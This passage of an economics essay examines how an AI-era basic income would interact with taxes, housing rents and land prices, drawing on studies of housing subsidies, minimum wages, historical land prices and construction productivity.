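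If the United States alone funds the payment with a corporate tax, companies invest elsewhere, the tax base shrinks and every group of Americans ends up worse off. With a progressive income tax or a value added tax, GDP in 2050 is 2 to 3 percent lower than with AI and no payment. That loss is small compared with the gain from AI, but the payment is small too, at about 5 percent of today's GDP and around 3 percent of the larger economy's. Each percent of GDP spent therefore still lowers output by nearly one percent. Automation makes the loss easier to bear mainly by making the country richer, and it does not much reduce the output lost per dollar raised by this kind of taxation.

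Although the economy shrinks in the Stanford model, the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans gain from the payment under either tax, even after wages, prices and interest rates adjust, while the best-paid quarter lose. The payment, however, is less than half of the $12,000 yardstick.

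## How much of a payment ends up in housing rents

The taxes that fund a basic income also affect rents, because they leave people who compete for homes with less to spend. *Universal Basic Income and the City* (Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2021) models the payment, the taxes and the housing market together for the New York area.

### A basic income in a model of New York

The model divides the area into Manhattan and everywhere else. Households choose where to live, how large a home to take, whether to rent or buy, how much to work and how much to save. Builders can add homes in both zones, but each new home costs more as a zone fills up. Every household then receives $5,000 a year, about 4 percent of average earnings. What happens to rents depends on who pays:

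| Source of the money | Rents | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income tax for everyone | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| More progressive income tax | −5.4% | −5.2% |
| Wealth tax | −3.0% | −2.9% |
| Half wealth tax, half corporate tax | −1.0% | −1.3% |
| Donor outside the city | +1.7% | +0.9% |

In the three-household example, new taxes cut the landlords' gain by four-fifths. Here they remove it because people also change their behaviour. With the general income tax, people work about 4 percent fewer hours and hold about 15 percent less wealth, so the area has less to spend. Households take homes that are 3.3 percent smaller on average, so the most expensive construction, such as the tallest towers, is no longer needed. Rents therefore fall partly because the city is poorer. About 62 percent of households end up worse off, although average welfare rises by 1 percent because the poorest gain so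 much.

When the money comes from outside, nobody pays more tax and rents rise by 2.0 percent in Manhattan and 2.7 percent elsewhere. The average rises by only 1.7 percent because some households leave Manhattan for the cheaper suburbs. For a home at the area's median rent of $2,432 a month, an increase of 2.0 to 2.7 percent would cost a tenant $580 to $800 a year, or 12 to 16 percent of the payment. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the capture formula described earlier predicts a similar increase of 2.8 percent for a 4 percent rise in income.

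Esmkhani and colleagues label the paper preliminary and incomplete. Their model assumes a fixed interest rate, which is reasonable for one city. If a national payment led the whole country to save less, interest rates would rise, people would cut their saving by less, and rents might not fall as much. The model also assumes a fixed population. A city that paid its residents with a donor's money would attract newcomers, who would push up rents, whereas a national payment would let some New Yorkers move somewhere cheaper. With only two zones, the model cannot show whether rents rise in poor neighbourhoods while the average falls.

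The payment is also small, at $5,000 a year. A couple would receive $24,000 a year under the $12,000 yardstick, nearly five times as much. When Esmkhani and colleagues doubled the payment to $10,000, the fall in house prices also roughly doubled.

### Why a housing subsidy raises rents more than cash

Most of the measured evidence comes from subsidies that people can use only for housing. These should raise rents more than cash does, and the supply-and-demand model shows by how much. Suppose the government pays a fixed percentage of every tenant's rent. The landlords' share of the subsidy is:

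**share captured = price elasticity of demand / (supply elasticity + price elasticity of demand)**

The formula for cash has the same denominator, but the numerator is the rent share multiplied by the income elasticity. With the values from the earlier example (a rent share of 30 percent, an income elasticity of 0.7 and a price elasticity of 0.5), the two compare like this:

| Supply elasticity | Share of a rent subsidy captured | Share of cash captured |
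|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% |

Landlords capture 2.4 times as much of a rent subsidy as of a cash payment, whatever the elasticity of housing supply. Both leave tenants with more money, but the subsidy also makes each extra room cheaper relative to everything else. The extra money accounts for 0.21 of the 0.5 price elasticity of demand, and the lower relative price accounts for the other 0.29.

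Real housing subsidies usually have a ceiling, which changes how they compare with cash. A tenant whose rent is already above the ceiling pays all of any increase herself, so she has as much reason to resist it as a tenant who receives cash instead. A tenant whose rent is below the ceiling may pay little or none of the increase. Studies of housing subsidies can therefore give very different results depending on whether the tenant or the subsidy covers a rent increase.

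### American vouchers

American housing vouchers protect tenants most from rent increases. The tenant pays a fixed share of her income, and the government pays the rest of the rent up to a ceiling. Suppose her share is $300 a month, the rent is $1,000 and the ceiling is $1,200. If the landlord raises the rent to $1,100, the government pays the extra $100. The Becker Friedman Institute points out that the landlord can do this without worrying that the tenant will leave.

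Garboden, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Rental Assistance and Landlords*, analysed interviews with 157 landlords and property managers in four cities. They concluded that landlords take advantage of the fact that tenants with housing vouchers have little reason to bargain over rent. Housing authorities have to check that each rent is reasonable for the area. Garboden and colleagues suggest also giving tenants a reason to bargain, by letting them keep part of what they save when they find a cheaper home. A tenant who receives cash instead of a voucher keeps all of the saving.

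Collinson and Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, studied what happened when the government corrected a decade of forecasting errors in its county voucher ceilings in 2005, which raised some of them sharply. Over the next six years, each extra dollar on the ceiling raised rents by 46 cents but improved the quality of the homes by only 5 cents' worth, so roughly 41 of the 46 cents bought no improvement. Voucher holders did benefit from another reform, in Dallas, which set higher ceilings in expensive neighbourhoods and lower ones in cheap neighbourhoods, because they moved to areas with less crime and poverty.

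Vouchers could also raise rents for people without them. Scott Susin compared the 90 largest metropolitan areas and estimated in 2002 that vouchers had raised rents for low-income tenants without one by 16 percent on average. He calculated that these tenants paid $8.2 billion more in rent, which exceeded the $5.8 billion in subsidy that voucher holders received. Edgar Olsen objected that rents may have been rising faster for other reasons in the areas that received more vouchers (cited in Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2019, *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*).

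Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross later studied an expansion of the voucher programme and found no change in average rents. Homes just below the rent ceiling became more expensive, and low-quality homes became cheaper as voucher holders moved to better ones. Their result is more convincing than Susin's because they compared rents before and after each area received a known number of new vouchers. It suggests that the extra demand stayed mostly in the part of the market where voucher holders were looking.

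### French housing aid

The French government extended housing aid to all low-income households in the early 1990s. Fack found in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* that each extra euro of aid raised new claimants' rent by 78 cents, and attributed this to a very low supply elasticity. In the subsidy formula, with a price elasticity of 0.5, a 78 percent share for landlords implies a supply elasticity of about 0.14, less than half of the lowest American average cited earlier. At that supply elasticity, landlords would capture about a third of a cash payment.

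The way France pays the aid probably added to the effect. *Housing benefits*, from the French policy research institute IPP, notes that landlords can easily identify some recipients, especially students, and that most landlords receive the money directly from the state. Landlords who are paid directly know exactly how much aid each tenant gets.

Trevien's study, described in a post for the Banque de France, compared similar urban areas that had received different amounts of aid since the reform. The effect on rents was strongest from 1995 to 1999. The supply of homes with three or more rooms hardly responded, and their rents stayed higher until at least 2016. For homes with one or two rooms, the effect faded after 2000, and the number of one-room rentals grew, mainly through new building. The French evidence therefore supports the formula's prediction that landlords keep less of the aid where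 builders can respond, although the effect on rents took several years to fade.

Rents also rose for tenants who received no aid. About 40 percent of private tenants in France receive aid, and Trevien suggests that landlords take this into account when they set a rent, before they know who will move in. Under a basic income, landlords would know that every applicant received the payment. But a landlord could use this to charge more only if other landlords also raised their rents or had no homes to offer.

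Trevien thinks merging housing aid into a single general benefit could reduce its effect on rents, but expects some effect to remain if the supply of homes does not grow.

Landlords can capture even more of a payment when it is tied to a place. Brewer and colleagues cite a study of grants for students in central Jerusalem, where landlords captured four-fifths of the value. Like Churchill's toll-free bridge, the grants increased demand in one small area, and landlords elsewhere could not compete for the money.

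### A British cut and a Finnish increase

British and Finnish tenants usually had to pay any rent increase themselves. In Britain, Housing Benefit covered the rent of low-income tenants up to a local cap, and about half of the private tenants who received it already had rents above what it paid. In 2011 and 2012 the government cut the benefit for about a million households, mainly by lowering the cap from the median local rent to the 30th percentile.

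Because the date of the cut depended on the month a tenant's claim had begun, Brewer and colleagues could compare tenants who had lost money with similar tenants who had not lost it yet, in a sample of about 240,000. Eleven months after the main cut, the average benefit was £6.84 a week lower and the rent on a comparable home was £0.79 a week lower. Landlords therefore bore about 11 percent of the cut and tenants the rest, though the landlords' share could be anywhere from nothing to about 40 percent.

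Some groups of tenants passed more of the loss on to landlords. Large families who had received enough for a five-bedroom home lost about £29 a week, and their rents fell by nearly £12, so landlords bore 40 percent of the loss. Single people aged 25 to 34 had their allowance cut from enough for a flat to enough for a room in a shared home. Landlords bore more than a third of that cut, and the tenants became 17 percentage points more likely to share. In expensive parts of London, tenants lost about £42 a week, but landlords bore only about 14 percent of it.

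Brewer and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily tenants can give up what the subsidy had paid for. A single person can move into a shared house more easily than a family can leave its area, so landlords have to lower the rent on a one-person flat. The subsidy formula implies the same, because a higher price elasticity raises the landlords' share. This could also explain why an earlier British study gave such a different result. In the mid-1990s the government cut the benefit only for new claimants with unusually high rents, and Stephen Gibbons and Alan Manning estimated that landlords bore 60 to 67 percent of the cut.

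How rents respond to a subsidy cut may not show how they would respond to an increase. Trevien warns that rents might fall less after a cut than they rose when the subsidy grew. Landlords may also have needed more than eleven months to respond. However, Brewer and colleagues found that rents also hardly adjusted among new claimants, who are more likely to be signing a new lease.

In 2015 Finland increased its housing allowance for tenants in small, expensive flats. A ceiling on rent per square metre had given these tenants little help, and the government replaced it with a ceiling on total rent. Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Incidence of Housing Allowances*, compared flats of 15 to 25 square metres with flats of 35 to 45. The allowance rose by about €68 a month more for the smaller flats than for the larger ones, nearly a third of its earlier level, but rents rose by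 only about €2 more.

Landlords therefore captured about 3 cents of each extra euro. When Eerola and colleagues followed the same flats over time, the estimate was 9 cents. Their preferred estimate, which uses the change in the allowance for each flat, is 1 cent and rules out anything above about 6 cents. For more than four-fifths of recipients, the ceiling was already below the rent, so the tenant would have paid any rent increase in full.

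The extra money also had little effect on where people lived. In the first years after the reform, recipients did not move into small flats more often or leave them less often. Eerola and colleagues suggest this is because moving is costly and many people claim the allowance only for a short time. In the later version of the study, *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies* (2024), Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues conclude that subsidies can help tenants even where housing supply is constrained, provided that the money does not change people's housing choices.

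The Finnish study measures only the gap in rents between small and larger flats. If the reform had raised all rents by €20, that gap would not have changed and the study would have shown no effect. This is a serious limitation because about 30 percent of private tenants received the allowance. A large general increase seems unlikely, however, because the reform gave tenants in mid-sized flats little extra money and most recipients did not move.

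### Minimum wages and rents

A higher minimum wage is closer to a cash payment than any of these subsidies are, because workers can spend the money on anything and pay the whole of any rent increase themselves. Minimum-wage studies are therefore the best available evidence of how much extra income goes toward higher rents, although they disagree.

*From Workplace to Residence*, the source of the earlier figure of 10 cents on the dollar, distinguishes where people work from where they live. If a city raises its minimum wage, workers who commute from the suburbs have more to spend on suburban homes. By comparing postal areas whose residents worked in different places, the researchers found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage at work raised rents at home by 0.69 percent. In their simulations, landlords would receive 9.3 cents of each extra dollar from a rise in the federal minimum wage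 from $7.25 to $9, and 11.2 cents from a rise in Chicago's from $13 to $14.

*Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?* (Bowdle 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares apartment buildings within the same metropolitan area, using 22 minimum-wage increases between 2013 and 2019. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised rents by 0.31 percent within two months, and by about 0.5 percent in low-cost buildings. Both effects then shrank and were statistically indistinguishable from zero within a year.

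Bowdle offers three possible reasons. Landlords may have raised rents only while the new wage was in the news, or they may have brought forward increases they would have made anyway. Landlords in nearby areas without a new minimum wage may also have raised rents a few months later, in which case the effect continued but no longer showed up in the comparison. The commuting results make this third explanation plausible, so Bowdle's estimate is probably too low.

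A third American study found that landlords captured much more. *Do minimum wage increases benefit intended households*, by Sumit Agarwal, Brent Ambrose and Moussa Diop, found that tenants in states that raised the minimum wage became about a quarter less likely to default on their rent, but that the benefit faded as landlords raised rents. According to The Balance's *Minimum wage increases helped workers pay the rent*, rents rose by an average of 7.6 percent, or $54 a month, taking a little more than half of the extra wages.

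That study used differences between states. When Bowdle compared buildings across the whole country, rents in places that raised their minimum wages seemed to follow a different trend even before the increase, so comparing states can make an existing trend look like an effect of the new wage. Estimates from outside the United States are also high. In Japan, Atsushi Yamagishi found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised rents by 2.5 to 4.5 percent. Ten cents on the dollar is the best single American estimate, but it is uncertain.

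Unlike a higher wage, a basic income would go to some people who have no job tying them to an expensive city. But it would also go to every tenant at once, so more people would compete for the same homes.

### Why cash trials cannot detect a rise in rents

Cash trials reach too few people to noticeably change prices, including rents. Suppose 500 tenants in a city with 500,000 rented homes receive a payment that makes each of them want 7 percent more housing. Total demand rises by 0.007 percent. If the price elasticities of supply and demand are both 0.5, rents also rise by 0.007 percent, or about 10 cents a month on a $1,500 flat. If every tenant received the payment, the rent on that flat would rise by $105 a month.

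Even a large rise would not appear in the results, because recipients and non-recipients rent in the same market and both would pay it.

Trials can show whether recipients get better homes at existing rents. In Philadelphia, the PHLHousing+ pilot gives some families monthly cash instead of a voucher. Cash recipients and voucher holders both reported better housing, and the cash recipients reported it sooner, according to Housing Solutions Lab's *Cash assistance for housing*. If every family in Philadelphia received the cash, they would compete for those better homes, and the improvement would be smaller unless the city added or renovated homes.

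To measure the effect on rents, a government would have to pay everyone in some randomly chosen cities and nobody in others, as the Kenyan researchers did on a small scale with villages. Paying $12,000 a year to each adult in ten metropolitan areas with a million adults each would cost $120 billion a year. People from elsewhere could also move in to collect the money. Because the money would come from outside the cities, the trial would test the last row of the New York table, in which rents rise, and not the rows in which local taxes fund the payments and rents fall.

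### A range for cash in tight and loose markets

The formula for cash gives a wide range because nobody knows exactly how much more housing tenants want when their income rises. The table uses RAND's low estimate of the income elasticity for renters and the value from the earlier examples, with rent at 30 percent of income and a price elasticity of 0.5:

| Income elasticity | Loose market (supply elasticity 2) | Middle (0.5) | Tight market (0.2) |
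|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 21% | 30% |

The measured results mostly fit the low row. Builders can add few homes in the first year, so supply is almost fixed, and the formula predicts that landlords capture 42 percent of a payment if the income elasticity is 0.7, but only 11 percent if it is 0.19. Landlords bore about 11 percent of the British cut and received about 10 percent of the extra wages in *From Workplace to Residence*, and the Finnish estimates were lower still. Housing Solutions Lab reports that when the United States tested housing allowances in the 1970s, households whose payments came with few conditions typically did not use them to get more or better housing.

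The low row may be too low for a permanent payment, though. People sign leases for a year or more and put off moving, so they could take several years to spend a higher income on housing. The studies that found little capture followed rents for a few months to five years. Over decades, rent has taken a roughly constant share of spending in Australia, which implies an income elasticity close to 1. A cautious estimate is that landlords would keep 2 to 8 cents of each dollar of cash in a loose market and 8 to 30 cents in a tight one, with the higher figures more likely as time passes. On a payment of $12,000 a year, that is roughly $270 to $1,000 in a loose market and $1,000 to $3,600 in a tight one.

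Tenants who spend half their income on rent would lose more, between 14 and 50 cents of each dollar in the tight market. Landlords' income requirements could limit this loss. Garboden and colleagues expect landlords to ask for an income of two to three times the rent. A payment of $1,000 a month would then raise the highest rent a tenant qualifies for by only $333 to $500, unless landlords relaxed the rule.

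None of these figures accounts for the taxes that might fund the payment. Cutting the figures by four-fifths, as in the three-household example, would lower the tight-market range from 8–30 cents to about 2–6 cents. In the New York model, landlords lose. The poorest tenants could still face higher rents where they compete mainly with other people who gain from the payment. Neither a two-zone model nor a scattered trial can measure how often that would happen.

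## Whether automation makes land and other scarce things dearer

The estimates of what landlords would keep start from today's prices. Automation could raise rents before anyone receives a payment, because making most things cheap would leave people with more money to spend on the few things machines can't make more of. A payment of $12,000 a year might then buy plenty of machine-made goods but less and less housing.

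### From nurses to land

In services, economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker and a nurse each earn $20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten chairs an hour, so the labour in each chair costs $2. The nurse makes one home visit an hour, so the labour in each visit costs $20. Better machines then let the factory worker make twenty chairs an hour. If competition for workers raises factory pay to $40, the labour in each chair still costs $2, but the hospital has to pay its nurses about $40 too or lose them. A visit used to cost as much as ten chairs and now costs as much as twenty, although nursing has not become less efficient.

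Wage earners lose nothing, because an hour of factory work still buys one visit, or twice as many chairs as before. Someone living on a fixed $40 a week loses, because that money used to buy two visits and now buys one.

Prices only partly explain why slow-growing sectors take up more of a rich economy. The economist Alex Imas points out in *What will be scarce?* that about 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are today. He cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that more than three-quarters of such shifts happen because people want different things as they get richer, and about a quarter because relative prices change.

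Advanced AI could end the cost disease in some services. If machines displaced millions of office workers and many of them retrained as carers, carers' pay could fall. The supply of land in central London can't grow in the same way. The price of a good location also depends almost entirely on what people will bid for it, whereas a nurse's pay depends partly on what she could earn elsewhere. The effect of automation on land prices therefore depends on how much money it frees and how much of that money people use to bid for land.

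### A model of where the savings go

Song (2026) works this out in a small model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*. People consume a good that machines make, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource, which can be thought of as human time. They can use the resource directly or turn it into the automated good. Automation lets each unit of the resource produce more of the automated good, whose price falls in proportion. People also own the land, so they receive its rent as income.

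The total rent on the fixed good is:

**scarcity rent = (β / γ) × (M − qX)**

M is the total amount of the general resource, q is the price of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy, so they spend qX on it. The weight β measures how much people value the fixed good, and the weight γ measures how much they value using the general resource directly.

Suppose M is 100 and people value land and direct use of the general resource equally, so that β = γ. If they spend 40 on automated goods, they use the other 60 of the resource directly and also spend 60 on land, which is the rent. Their income is 100 from the resource and 60 from owning land, which equals their spending of 40 + 60 + 60. If spending on automated goods falls to 20, the rent rises to 80.

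A lower price for automated goods does not guarantee this. Starting from spending of 40, suppose the price halves:

| Automated goods bought | Spending on them | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 20 | 80 |
| Half as many again | 30 | 70 |
| Twice as many | 40 | 60 |
| Three times as many | 60 | 40 |

If the price of automated goods halves, rents rise only if people buy less than twice as many, so that their total spending on those goods falls. Even if automated goods became free and people spent nothing on them, the rent would reach only 100.

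In Song's model, where everyone is alike, the effect of automation on rents depends on people's tastes. The relative curvature, ρ (rho), is the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when people have 1 percent more. If ρ is 2, doubling the amount people have cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter, as might happen with bread. If ρ is 0.5, the next unit keeps about 70 percent of its value after a doubling, and people go on buying. Rents rise with automation if ρ is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and fall if it is below 1.

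In Song's simulation, each person starts with 10 units of the general resource, and machines become 100,000 times as productive. With ρ at 1.8, the price of the fixed good rises from about 2.8 to 9.9. With ρ at 0.6, it falls from about 3.8 to almost nothing, because people put nearly everything they have into automated goods.

### What the model implies about payments

Transferring a dollar from one person to another raises rents if the recipient spends a larger share of extra money on the fixed good than the payer does. Which of them is poorer does not matter in itself. In the earlier three-household example, the poorest household spent 35 cents of each extra dollar on housing, and the richest cut its housing spending by 14 cents for each dollar it lost. In Song's model, moving $8,000 from the richest to the poorest would raise total rents by about $1,950 if the amount of housing were fixed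 and the richest household owned all the land. That is slightly more than the $1,680 calculated earlier, mainly because the landlord also spends some of the new rent on housing.

A tax-funded payment would more likely raise rents slightly than lower them, because the studies of renters described earlier suggest that housing takes a larger share of poor households' budgets than of rich ones'. It would lower rents if poor households had small, stable housing costs and rich ones spent most of any extra money on homes in better locations.

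When β equals γ, each person's share of the fixed good is the average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the land. A tenant with average purchasing power and no land therefore gets half the average amount of housing. A basic income raises her purchasing power, but her share of the land stays at zero.

Dividing the land equally would not always make housing more equal, however. In one of Song's simulations, the people with the most land have the least purchasing power, like pensioners who own their homes. Their land offsets their low purchasing power, so giving everyone the same amount of land makes access to housing less equal.

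The model assumes one fixed good, perfect competition, no construction, no migration and a constant total of the general resource, M. If AI made that resource more plentiful too, rents would rise even with no change in spending on automated goods. Doubling M to 200 while spending stays at 40 would raise the rent from 60 to 160. All the numbers come from simulations, and Song has not tested any of the model's predictions on real data.

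Song also used generative AI extensively for the algebra, code and drafting, and writes that the human authors still had to check every proof before submission. This matters little for the rent formula, which anyone can check by adding up the budgets, but the claims about uniqueness and stability deserve more caution. The formula is most useful as a guide to what to measure, because it shows that cheap machine-made goods raise rents only if people also spend less on them in total.

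### What a payment would buy

Suppose housing takes 35 percent of a household's budget and automation halves the price of everything else. If rents rise by half, the household's old basket of purchases costs 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1.5, or 85 percent of what it did. A monthly payment of $1,000 then buys what about $1,180 used to buy. If rents double instead, the basket costs 102.5 percent of its old price, and the same payment buys what $976 used to buy, even though everything except housing costs half as much.

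The rise in rents that wipes out the gain is:

**break-even rise in rents = fall in other prices × (1 − h) / h**

Here h is the share of the budget that goes on housing. The result varies a great deal between households:

| Housing share of budget | Basket if rents rise by half | Basket if rents double | Break-even rise in rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −30% | −20% | 200% |
| 31% | −19% | −3% | 111% |
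| 35% | −15% | +2.5% | 93% |
| 50% | no change | +25% | 50% |

The second row roughly describes the median American renter, who spends 31 percent of income on housing. A homeowner with no mortgage would do better than the household in any of these rows, because rising rents cost her nothing.

These figures assume that people keep buying the same things. Some would take a smaller flat and buy more of what had become cheap, so the true loss would be smaller and the gain larger.

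Linking the payment to consumer prices would not protect the tenants who need it most. In the case where rents rise by half, a price index based on a household that spends 35 percent of its budget on rent falls by 15 percent, and an indexed payment falls from $1,000 to $850. The cost of living for a tenant who spends half her budget on rent is unchanged, so her payment buys 15 percent less.

### Land prices since 1870

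Machines have been making goods cheaper for two centuries, so the past offers some evidence on what happens to land prices. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger assembled house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices were roughly flat until the mid-twentieth century, then rose 3.3 times between 1950 and 2012.

To find out why, they split the price of a home into land and building. If each accounts for half the value, then:

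**growth in house prices = √(growth in land prices × growth in building costs)**

Real construction costs rose by a factor of 1.5 between 1950 and 2012, so land prices must have risen by a factor of 7.5 to produce the increase in house prices. On this calculation, land accounts for 84 percent of the rise. The figure is 76 percent if land makes up a quarter of a home's value, and 92 percent if three-quarters. Knoll and colleagues inferred these land prices, but the estimates closely match recorded prices in the four countries where they could compare them.

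The earlier period counts against the view that automation always enriches landowners. For seventy years after Henry George published *Progress and Poverty* in 1879, land prices in these countries did not rise as he had predicted. They were flat before the First World War, even as incomes and populations grew, then fell substantially between the wars and did not return to their 1913 level until the 1970s. Railways, trams and cars probably help to explain this, because they let people live on cheap land further out.

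House price growth also differed widely between countries. Over the whole period, real prices rose by about 0.4 percent a year in Germany and about 2 percent a year in Australia. Japan was the only country where they fell significantly over the last two decades. All these countries had access to much the same machines, so population, lending and building rules must account for a good deal of the difference.

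Real house prices have risen by an average of about 1.9 percent a year since 1950. At that pace, they would take about 35 years to rise as much as rents do in the doubling case above, with rents measured against the cost of the whole basket. Rents would probably take longer, since house prices also rise when interest rates fall or buyers expect higher rents later. The doubling case would arrive within a decade or two only if automation sped up the historical trend.

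National accounts offer a second sign of scarcity. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie 2015) measures the share of income that goes to owners of capital in the seven largest rich economies, after subtracting depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines. Housing's part of this share grew from about 3 percent of income in 1948 to 9 percent in 2010, while the part from the rest of the private sector fell from 23 to 20 percent. Housing therefore accounted for the whole long-run increase in capital's share.

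Rognlie tested the popular explanation that owners accumulated more capital, and found that it holds only if machines can replace workers far more easily than most evidence suggests. He thinks scarcer land and more expensive construction explain more of the increase. People ended up with less housing than they otherwise would have, but because they are reluctant to cut back on it, rents rose by a larger percentage than the quantity of housing fell.

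The 9 percent includes the rent that tenants pay landlords and the rent that national accounts estimate homeowners would pay for their own homes, so much of the gain went to ordinary families who had bought a house early enough.

### What economists expect to stay scarce

Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that many goods would eventually become far cheaper, but that the prices of luxuries and naturally scarce things such as land might rise even more sharply, according to Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments*. In slides published by the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek describes a similar outcome, in which machine-made goods keep getting cheaper and the inputs to the human economy, such as the "human touch", become the bottleneck.

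Imas also expects richer consumers to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, meaning services such as teaching, care and hospitality in which human presence is part of what the customer wants. One reason is that people value what others cannot have. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, buyers offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some other people, picked at random, could not get it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, participants valued a human-made art print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made one 21 percent more.

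Imas applies this to jobs, and notes separately that land, energy and computing power could also absorb a great deal of income. The experimental findings arguably apply even better to where people live than to haircuts or art prints. Houses by a park are scarce by nature, and everyone who lives in one knows that others would like to. But people cannot bid for land with money they spend on tutors and restaurants, so a large relational sector would hold rents down.

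Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that people will run out of automated things to buy. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that automation would give everyone enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share of their money they spend on singers stayed negligible.

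Trammell's argument is about wages, but it also applies to land through Song's formula. If new automated products keep total spending on automation high, little money moves to scarce things and rents need not rise. But the decades since 1950 brought television, air travel, computers and the internet, and the price of land still rose 7.5 times, which is a reason not to rely on this effect.

The evidence supports neither extreme. As described earlier, the share of spending that goes on rent in Australia has been roughly constant, which is what would happen if rents and incomes grew together. If they do, a payment that rose only with average prices would slowly buy less housing, so it would have to be linked to average income to keep up with rents.

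### Computing power and energy

Chips and electricity could become scarce too, but producers can make more of both. Over the long run, computing has followed the same pattern as food. The number of transistors in the world has grown by a factor of trillions, but the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to research by Chad Jones that Patel mentions. Trammell describes the value of computation as halving every eighteen months because people run out of good uses for it so quickly.

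AI may have reversed the pattern for now. Patel noted that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. As models improve, customers can get more valuable work from each hour on a chip, so they bid more for it.

In Song's model, a fixed stock of chips earns a lasting rent only if people keep wanting more AI than the chips can provide. If people want a fixed amount of AI output, better technology lets each chip do more, and the rent on chips falls from 64 to almost zero. If the chips put a hard limit on how much AI people can use and people always want more, the rent rises from 446 to 607.

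Owners of AI chips would not keep all of even a high rent. Unlike land, which doesn't wear out, chips lose value quickly, so their owners have to spend much of the income on replacements. Rognlie points out that in an industry relying on short-lived software, capital's share of income can likewise be large before depreciation and small after it.

Few households rent chips directly, but expensive computing and energy would slow the fall in other prices. In the example where rents rise by half, the basket becomes 15 percent cheaper because all other prices halve. If those prices fell by only a quarter, the basket would cost 1 percent more than before. Higher electricity prices alone could also cut much of the saving. If energy took 5 percent of the budget and its price doubled, with all else as in the example, the basket would be 7.5 percent cheaper instead of 15 percent.

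Building power stations and data centres can relieve these shortages, but *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (2026) finds that buildings have become more expensive in rich countries, while equipment has become cheaper. About half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 reflects falling productivity in the building industry. In the paper's model of the United States, cheaper equipment adds 1.32 percentage points a year to growth and more expensive structures subtract 0.50. Unless builders become more productive, construction could hold back computing and energy as well as housing.

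### Robots on building sites

Output per hour in American construction grew only 1.1 times from 1947 to 2010, while in manufacturing it grew 8.6 times, according to figures cited in *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025). Building 100 square feet of house took about 85 hours of work in 1962 and takes about 86.5 today, although modern houses are better insulated and safer. Difficulties in measuring quality explain some of the gap, but the Richmond Fed reported in 2025 that construction's productivity growth would still trail the wider economy's by nearly 2 percentage points a year after correcting for them.

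Many companies have tried to move the work into factories. Potter gives several reasons why this has saved so little:

- Sites differ in slope, soil, climate and rules, and the United States has about 20,000 authorities that issue building permits.
- Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but only about 1 million new single-family homes, so a factory has fewer units over which to spread its costs.
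- A factory has to cut a house into pieces that fit on a lorry, strengthen them for the journey and join them together again on site.
- Timber, concrete and plasterboard are already among the cheapest manufactured materials per pound.

General-purpose robots could avoid some of these problems. A factory machine needs every house to be the same, but a robot that can see and plan could work on site and adapt to a slope or an odd-shaped roof much as a carpenter does. No such robots yet build houses at scale, but AI is meant to cope with the variation that earlier machines handled badly.

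Even if robots did all the work of building a home, the savings would be limited. Construction accounts for around 60 percent of the price of a new American single-family home, and labour for about half of that, or roughly 30 percent of the price. On a $500,000 home, that is $150,000. Robots that did the work for a third of the cost would save $100,000, or 20 percent of the price. They might also make materials cheaper, but by less, since factories already produce them efficiently.

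Who receives the $100,000 depends on whether the number of new homes is limited. Where builders can build as many homes as people want, competition brings the price down to about $400,000. In a city that permits only a fixed number of new homes, buyers are still willing to pay $500,000, so builders bid against each other for plots until land costs $100,000 more per home. Cheaper construction then enriches landowners without making tenants better off. It could still help tenants indirectly if it led the city to permit more homes.

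As a rough guide, the formula from Knoll and colleagues implies that homes would cost the same as before if robots halved the cost of building and land doubled in price.

### Distance and planning rules

Cheaper travel and remote work increase the amount of land that people can use. If people are willing to live twice as far from a city centre, the area within reach quadruples. Self-driving cars could make people willing to live further out by letting them work or sleep on the way, and so could a basic income large enough for some people to stop commuting. Land prices stayed flat for a long time before 1950, which suggests that better transport can offset the effect of decades of rising incomes.

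It doesn't make the countryside permanently cheap, though. In the five countries for which Knoll and colleagues compared urban and rural house prices after 1970, both rose strongly, urban prices somewhat more. The real price of farmland has more than doubled since 1900. People who leave expensive places shift some of the demand to the places they move to. Many also want to live near family, friends or other people generally, and automation doesn't create more places that are close to everybody.

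Looser planning rules allow more homes to be built, and they may also make builders more efficient. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* finds that American areas with stricter land-use rules have particularly small and unproductive building firms. It roughly calculates that homebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers, assuming that half of the observed link between size and productivity is causal. If that gain applied to labour alone, the labour in a $500,000 home would cost about $94,000 instead of $150,000, which would cut the price by 11 percent without any automation.

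Some rules add costs to each building. American codes have generally required two staircases in apartment buildings that would need only one in Europe, though several places have changed this requirement. According to a 2023 survey that Potter cites, building a townhouse in San Francisco or New York costs nearly twice as much as building a detached house in Houston or Dallas. Matching the cheaper cities would therefore save more than most inventions.

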